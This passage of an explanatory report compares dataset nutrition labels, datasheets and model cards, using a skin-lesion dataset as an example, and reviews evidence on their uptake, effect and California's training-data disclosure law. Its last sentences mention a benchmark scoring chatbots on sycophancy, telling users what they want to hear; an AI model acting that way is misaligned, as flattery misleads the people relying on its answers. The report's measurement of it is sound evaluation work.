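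Independent checking is also difficult on a large scale. In 2023 the project studied quality measures for the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a platform managed by the Centre for Humanitarian Data for sharing data about crises. It concluded that the platform should decide what information to collect and how to display it, but should let others assess the datasets, since no single team knows every region and subject. Data providers have much of that knowledge, and outside validators could add credibility.

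For the same platform, the project tried out a score based on how much information about a dataset is available, not on the quality of that information. Software can calculate such a score easily, but an owner could get full marks for a bad dataset by documenting it carefully. The project also warned that some ways of measuring quality could discourage organisations from sharing data.

### The missing statistics

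Chmielinski and colleagues replaced the 2018 label's statistics with written answers, but expected to bring numbers back as additional modules. In 2025, Li and colleagues still described quantitative summaries, such as charts of the data's distribution, and further automation as work in progress.

Leaving out statistics lowers the risk of exposing private records, but it makes the label depend more on what its maker notices. A count would show that only 393 of SLICE-3D's lesions are malignant, even if nobody had thought to ask about class imbalance. Until labels include statistics again, a developer with access to the data should use the label to decide what to look for, then count the relevant rows or images before training a model.

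## When to use a label, a datasheet or a model card, and what is known of the label's effect

The label is one of several standard documents for machine learning. Two better-known ones, proposed in 2018, are the datasheet, which describes a dataset at greater length, and the model card, which describes a trained model. Many projects need more than one of these documents.

### The three documents compared

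In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for data. Their datasheet is a set of questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

A datasheet's questions are meant to help a dataset's creators as much as its later users. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, when creators can still change their plans to address consent or missing groups. They also oppose automating the answers, because answering is meant to make creators think. The label's makers, by contrast, hope to automate more of their process, and a label usually describes a dataset that already exists.

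Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, wanted people to be able to compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as on the usual measures of performance. A model card has nine sections, according to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023). They identify the model and its purpose, set out the conditions and measures used to judge it, describe its training and test data, give the results in numbers, and end with ethical questions and advice to users. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), a card should be one or two pages long and break results down by group, including combinations such as age and sex.

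| | Label | Datasheet | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | A dataset | A dataset | A trained model |
| Usual writer | The owner, or an outside team with the owner's help | The dataset's creators | The model's developers |
| Main readers | Data scientists choosing a dataset | The creators themselves, and people deciding whether and how to use the data | Developers, buyers and regulators comparing models |
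| Length | A web page with sections that expand | Written answers to more than 50 questions | A page or two |
| Best time to read it | Before choosing a dataset | Before training, and again if the model behaves oddly | Before adopting the model |

The choice between a label and a datasheet was clearer with the 2018 label, which described a dataset in numbers where a datasheet used words. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) treats the two as complementary on that basis. The redesigned label dropped the statistics and took many of its questions from datasheets, so it now works more like a summary for readers in a hurry.

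The label saves less time for the person who makes it, since by one count it has 51 questions and the datasheet has 56. Someone creating a dataset should therefore start with the datasheet and reuse the answers in a label. A label alone makes more sense for an outside team describing someone else's data, since outsiders often cannot say why the creators made their decisions. Gebru and colleagues wrote datasheets for two existing datasets, but they picked ones with unusually good documentation.

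### What each would tell the developer and buyer of a skin-lesion classifier

Suppose a company uses SLICE-3D, the set of skin-lesion pictures described earlier, to train a model that sorts photographs sent in by patients, and a clinic is considering buying the model.

| Document | What the developer learns | What the clinic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The data suits this kind of sorting, but lacks skin tones and some rare cancers | Which patients and diagnoses to ask the seller about |
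| Datasheet | How the centres chose the lesions, and what evidence supports each diagnosis | Whether the patients consented, and whether they resemble its own patients |
| Model card | Where the model fails, and how it compares with other models | What share of cancers the model misses, and in which groups |

SLICE-3D's creators published a detailed paper that covers much of what a datasheet would. In a datasheet, they would also explain how they obtained and checked the diagnoses, and the developer would learn that most of the benign diagnoses are assumptions.

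Only the model card can show how well the model works. In an invented example, the developer tests the model on 200 cancers and it finds 180, so its sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, is 90%. The model finds 167 of the 180 cancers on lighter skin (93%), but only 13 of the 20 on darker skin (65%). Because there are only 20 cancers on darker skin, the 95% confidence interval for that group's sensitivity runs from about 43% to 82%, so the card should give the counts as well as the percentages.

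No description of the training data could supply these figures, because they also depend on how the developer trained the model. Shen, Liu and colleagues point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that developers can give extra weight to examples from small groups. They conclude that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

The model card can report results by skin tone only if someone recorded skin tone for the test images. SLICE-3D has no such records, so the developer needs other images to test results by skin tone. A developer who reads the label will know this before training begins. The clinic should ask for the model card first, and consult the label if the card has no figure for some of the clinic's patients.

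### Which format suits health data

Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, compared five formats for describing health datasets. They had previously picked a format for a diabetes dataset without knowing the alternatives well. They chose the Healthsheet, a version of the datasheet that a Google team adapted for health data. Two of the other formats also come from Google. One is the Data Card, a modular summary, and the other is a set of three documents modelled on software development, which the study calls "Accountability Documentation".

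The formats often use different words for the same information. Six annotators therefore broke each template into single items, such as "details about the funding of the dataset", and gave matching items the same name. They settled disagreements by discussion and used software to find duplicates they had missed. This left 138 different items, of which 76 appear in only one format.

| Format | Structure | Items | Items in no other format |
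|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 56 questions | 47 | 1 |
| Label | 51 questions | 43 | 14 |
| Accountability Documentation | 3 documents | 49 | 21 |
| Healthsheet | 83 questions | 67 | 12 |
| Data Card | 15 themes | 53 | 28 |

The label is the only one of the five that records who wrote the documentation, how well they knew the dataset and whom they consulted. This helps readers judge a label, because a dataset's owner and an outsider have different knowledge and motives. The label also lists the expertise needed to use the data.

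To judge suitability, Heinke and colleagues did the same with the 18 STANDING Together recommendations for documenting health data, breaking them down into 51 items. The Healthsheet covers the most items, 29, and the Data Card the fewest, 16. Thirteen items appear in none of the five formats, including the creators' competing interests and any attempts to reduce bias. Heinke and colleagues conclude that no format fully suits health data and recommend developing a standard one.

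The counts are a rough guide, because a missing keyword counts as much as a missing record of consent. They also cover only the standard templates, and people who fill in a Data Card can add whatever they like. For now, a hospital publishing data for AI could reasonably start from the Healthsheet and add the 22 recommended items it lacks.

### The CLeAR framework's advice

More generally, *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) recommends that documentation be comparable, legible, actionable (useful to its readers) and robust (kept up to date). It doesn't rank the formats, perhaps because people who worked on the label, datasheets, model cards and IBM's FactSheets all helped write it.

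The paper describes how these aims conflict. The label's fixed questions make datasets easier to compare, but some don't apply to every dataset. A label made by hand is also hard to keep current when the data changes quickly. FactSheets let owners write their own questions, which makes comparison harder. A full datasheet may be too long and technical for a lay reader. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, found that the most useful sections of a model card, on bias, risks and limitations, were also the hardest to write.

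Chmielinski and colleagues advise teams to look at existing formats first, start documenting during development, revise often and match the level of detail to a particular audience. They suggest writing separate documents for different readers, or one layered document with a summary on top and technical detail below. A label linked to a datasheet would fit that advice well. They also caution that a large, old system made up of many models can be extremely hard to document after the fact.

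This guidance comes from experienced practitioners, and much of it is untested. The paper's open questions include how much detail is right and what effects automation has.

### How many labels exist

Heinke and colleagues also looked for finished documents in each format's own papers and website, in journal articles that cited those papers, and on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 260 documents covering 254 datasets, although their figures for the separate formats add up to 257.

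| Format | Documents found | For health datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 176 | 11 |
| Data Card | 55 | 1 |
| Label | 24 | 4 |
| Healthsheet | 2 | 2 |
| Accountability Documentation | 0 | 0 |

At least 24 labels existed by September 2024, when the searches ended. The true number is probably higher, because the searches missed private documents and anything newer. But labels should be easier to find than datasheets, because the project expects people to publish them on its site. Datasheets outnumber labels by about seven to one overall but by less than three to one for health data, perhaps because the project has worked closely with dermatologists.

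Citation counts greatly overstate how much documentation formats are used. Heinke and colleagues could analyse 1,332 articles citing the datasheet paper, and found only 64 that contained or mentioned an actual datasheet. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) nevertheless takes more than 2,000 citations each as a sign that datasheets and model cards are popular.

One reason for the low numbers is the work involved. The Healthsheet for the diabetes dataset took more than 15 people over two months, and Heinke and colleagues know of no career or funding rewards for such work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides both datasheets and labels for Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, three popular datasets in fairness research, but uses a shorter format of its own for the rest because doing the same for them would have taken too much work.

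The best-known dataset with a label is probably LAION-5B, a collection of images and text used to train large models, which Li and colleagues give as an example from outside healthcare. It is far larger than the 10,000 rows that the 2018 prototype allowed. Because it consists of links to images on the web, its contents shrink as pages disappear, but the label doesn't change until someone revises it.

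Other activity is harder to count as uptake of the label. The Data Nutrition Project's work with the Humanitarian Data Exchange in 2023 produced advice on quality measures and a trial score. The project also lists a collaboration with Microsoft Research on ASL Citizen, a dataset of American Sign Language, but this may not have produced a published label. The project has also had some indirect influence through *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for judging how open an AI model is, which bases its requirements for data cards on the project's guidelines.

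Several plans should not be counted as evidence of the label's effect until they have results. The case study *Dataset Nutrition Label* announced 10 to 20 labels for popular Harvard datasets, and a certification scheme with AI Global and the World Economic Forum. Consumer Reports listed a library of labels for high-impact datasets and user research with data scientists among the plans for 2023 and beyond.

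### Evidence that labels change anything

The label's effect remains uncertain, so the planned user research would have helped most. In late 2025 Li and colleagues, whose team included the project's leader, still called the label's direct impact on dataset choice and model performance "underexplored". Their article shows that a team can make a frank and useful label, but it does not compare developers with and without the label.

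Heinke and colleagues came closer to testing the label with readers by surveying 29 people who produce or use health data. Each participant reviewed the template of a randomly assigned format and could then review others. Data users gave 45 ratings of overall usefulness, of which 37 were "useful" or "very useful". Every section of the label got one of those ratings from at least half of the people who assessed it. Data producers were less positive, and at least half of those who assessed the label found one or more sections difficult to prepare.

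These results are encouraging but weak. Each format received only 7 to 11 ratings from users and 4 to 6 from producers, which is too few to rank the formats. Many participants came through the researchers' own networks and may care more about documentation than most. They also judged templates and didn't have to choose a dataset using the information, so the ratings measure only how useful they expected it to be.

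Some participants said that the label lacked information on ethical approval and that the datasheet lacked ethics-board and consent procedures, although both formats cover ethical review and the datasheet has several questions on consent. The participants may have wanted more detail or overlooked what was there. If people reviewing a template miss a question, a busy developer may well miss the answer, which is an argument for the label's shorter display.

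Research on related documents is also mixed. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) reviewed 37 formats and 21 empirical studies and found that practitioners often face obstacles that keep documentation from achieving its goals. The privacy-label experiment described earlier had better results, but it tested how well people found information, not what they then chose.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, measured behaviour more directly and reported a moderate effect of the cards on downloads. But downloads are a poor measure of a dataset label's success, because a good label should sometimes put people off. A developer who reads about SLICE-3D's missing skin tones and chooses another dataset has used the label well.

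Labels could also have unwanted effects. Shen and colleagues give the example of sesame in American food. Once companies had to declare it as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be punished for over-reporting it. Someone who marks every risk on a dataset label as "risky" is protected in the same way, but the label no longer helps anyone choose. Labels could be inaccurate, too. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the FDA found wrong amounts of vitamins A and C on 48% of the products it sampled, even though a laboratory can measure those amounts.

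### Disclosure in 2026

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Shen and colleagues trace such laws partly to academics' calls for "nutrition facts for AI", citing the 2018 label and CLeAR. The CLeAR paper appeared about four months after the Californian bill, so it cannot have inspired it, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) quotes the paper at length in explaining why transparency matters. OpenAI and Google responded to the law with short, vague statements. Anthropic gave more detail, but still too little, in Shen and colleagues' view, to change how companies train models. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even fuller summaries would show what is in a dataset but not why or how its makers put it there. Datasheets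 cover some of those reasons, but Orr warns that documentation often makes messy decisions look orderly in hindsight. MIT's *AI Nutrition Label*, part of a project called ImpactBench, uses the food-label format but has more in common with a model card than with a dataset label, because it describes how chatbots behave. It scores models on qualities such as factual accuracy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using simulated conversations, an automated judge and human checks.
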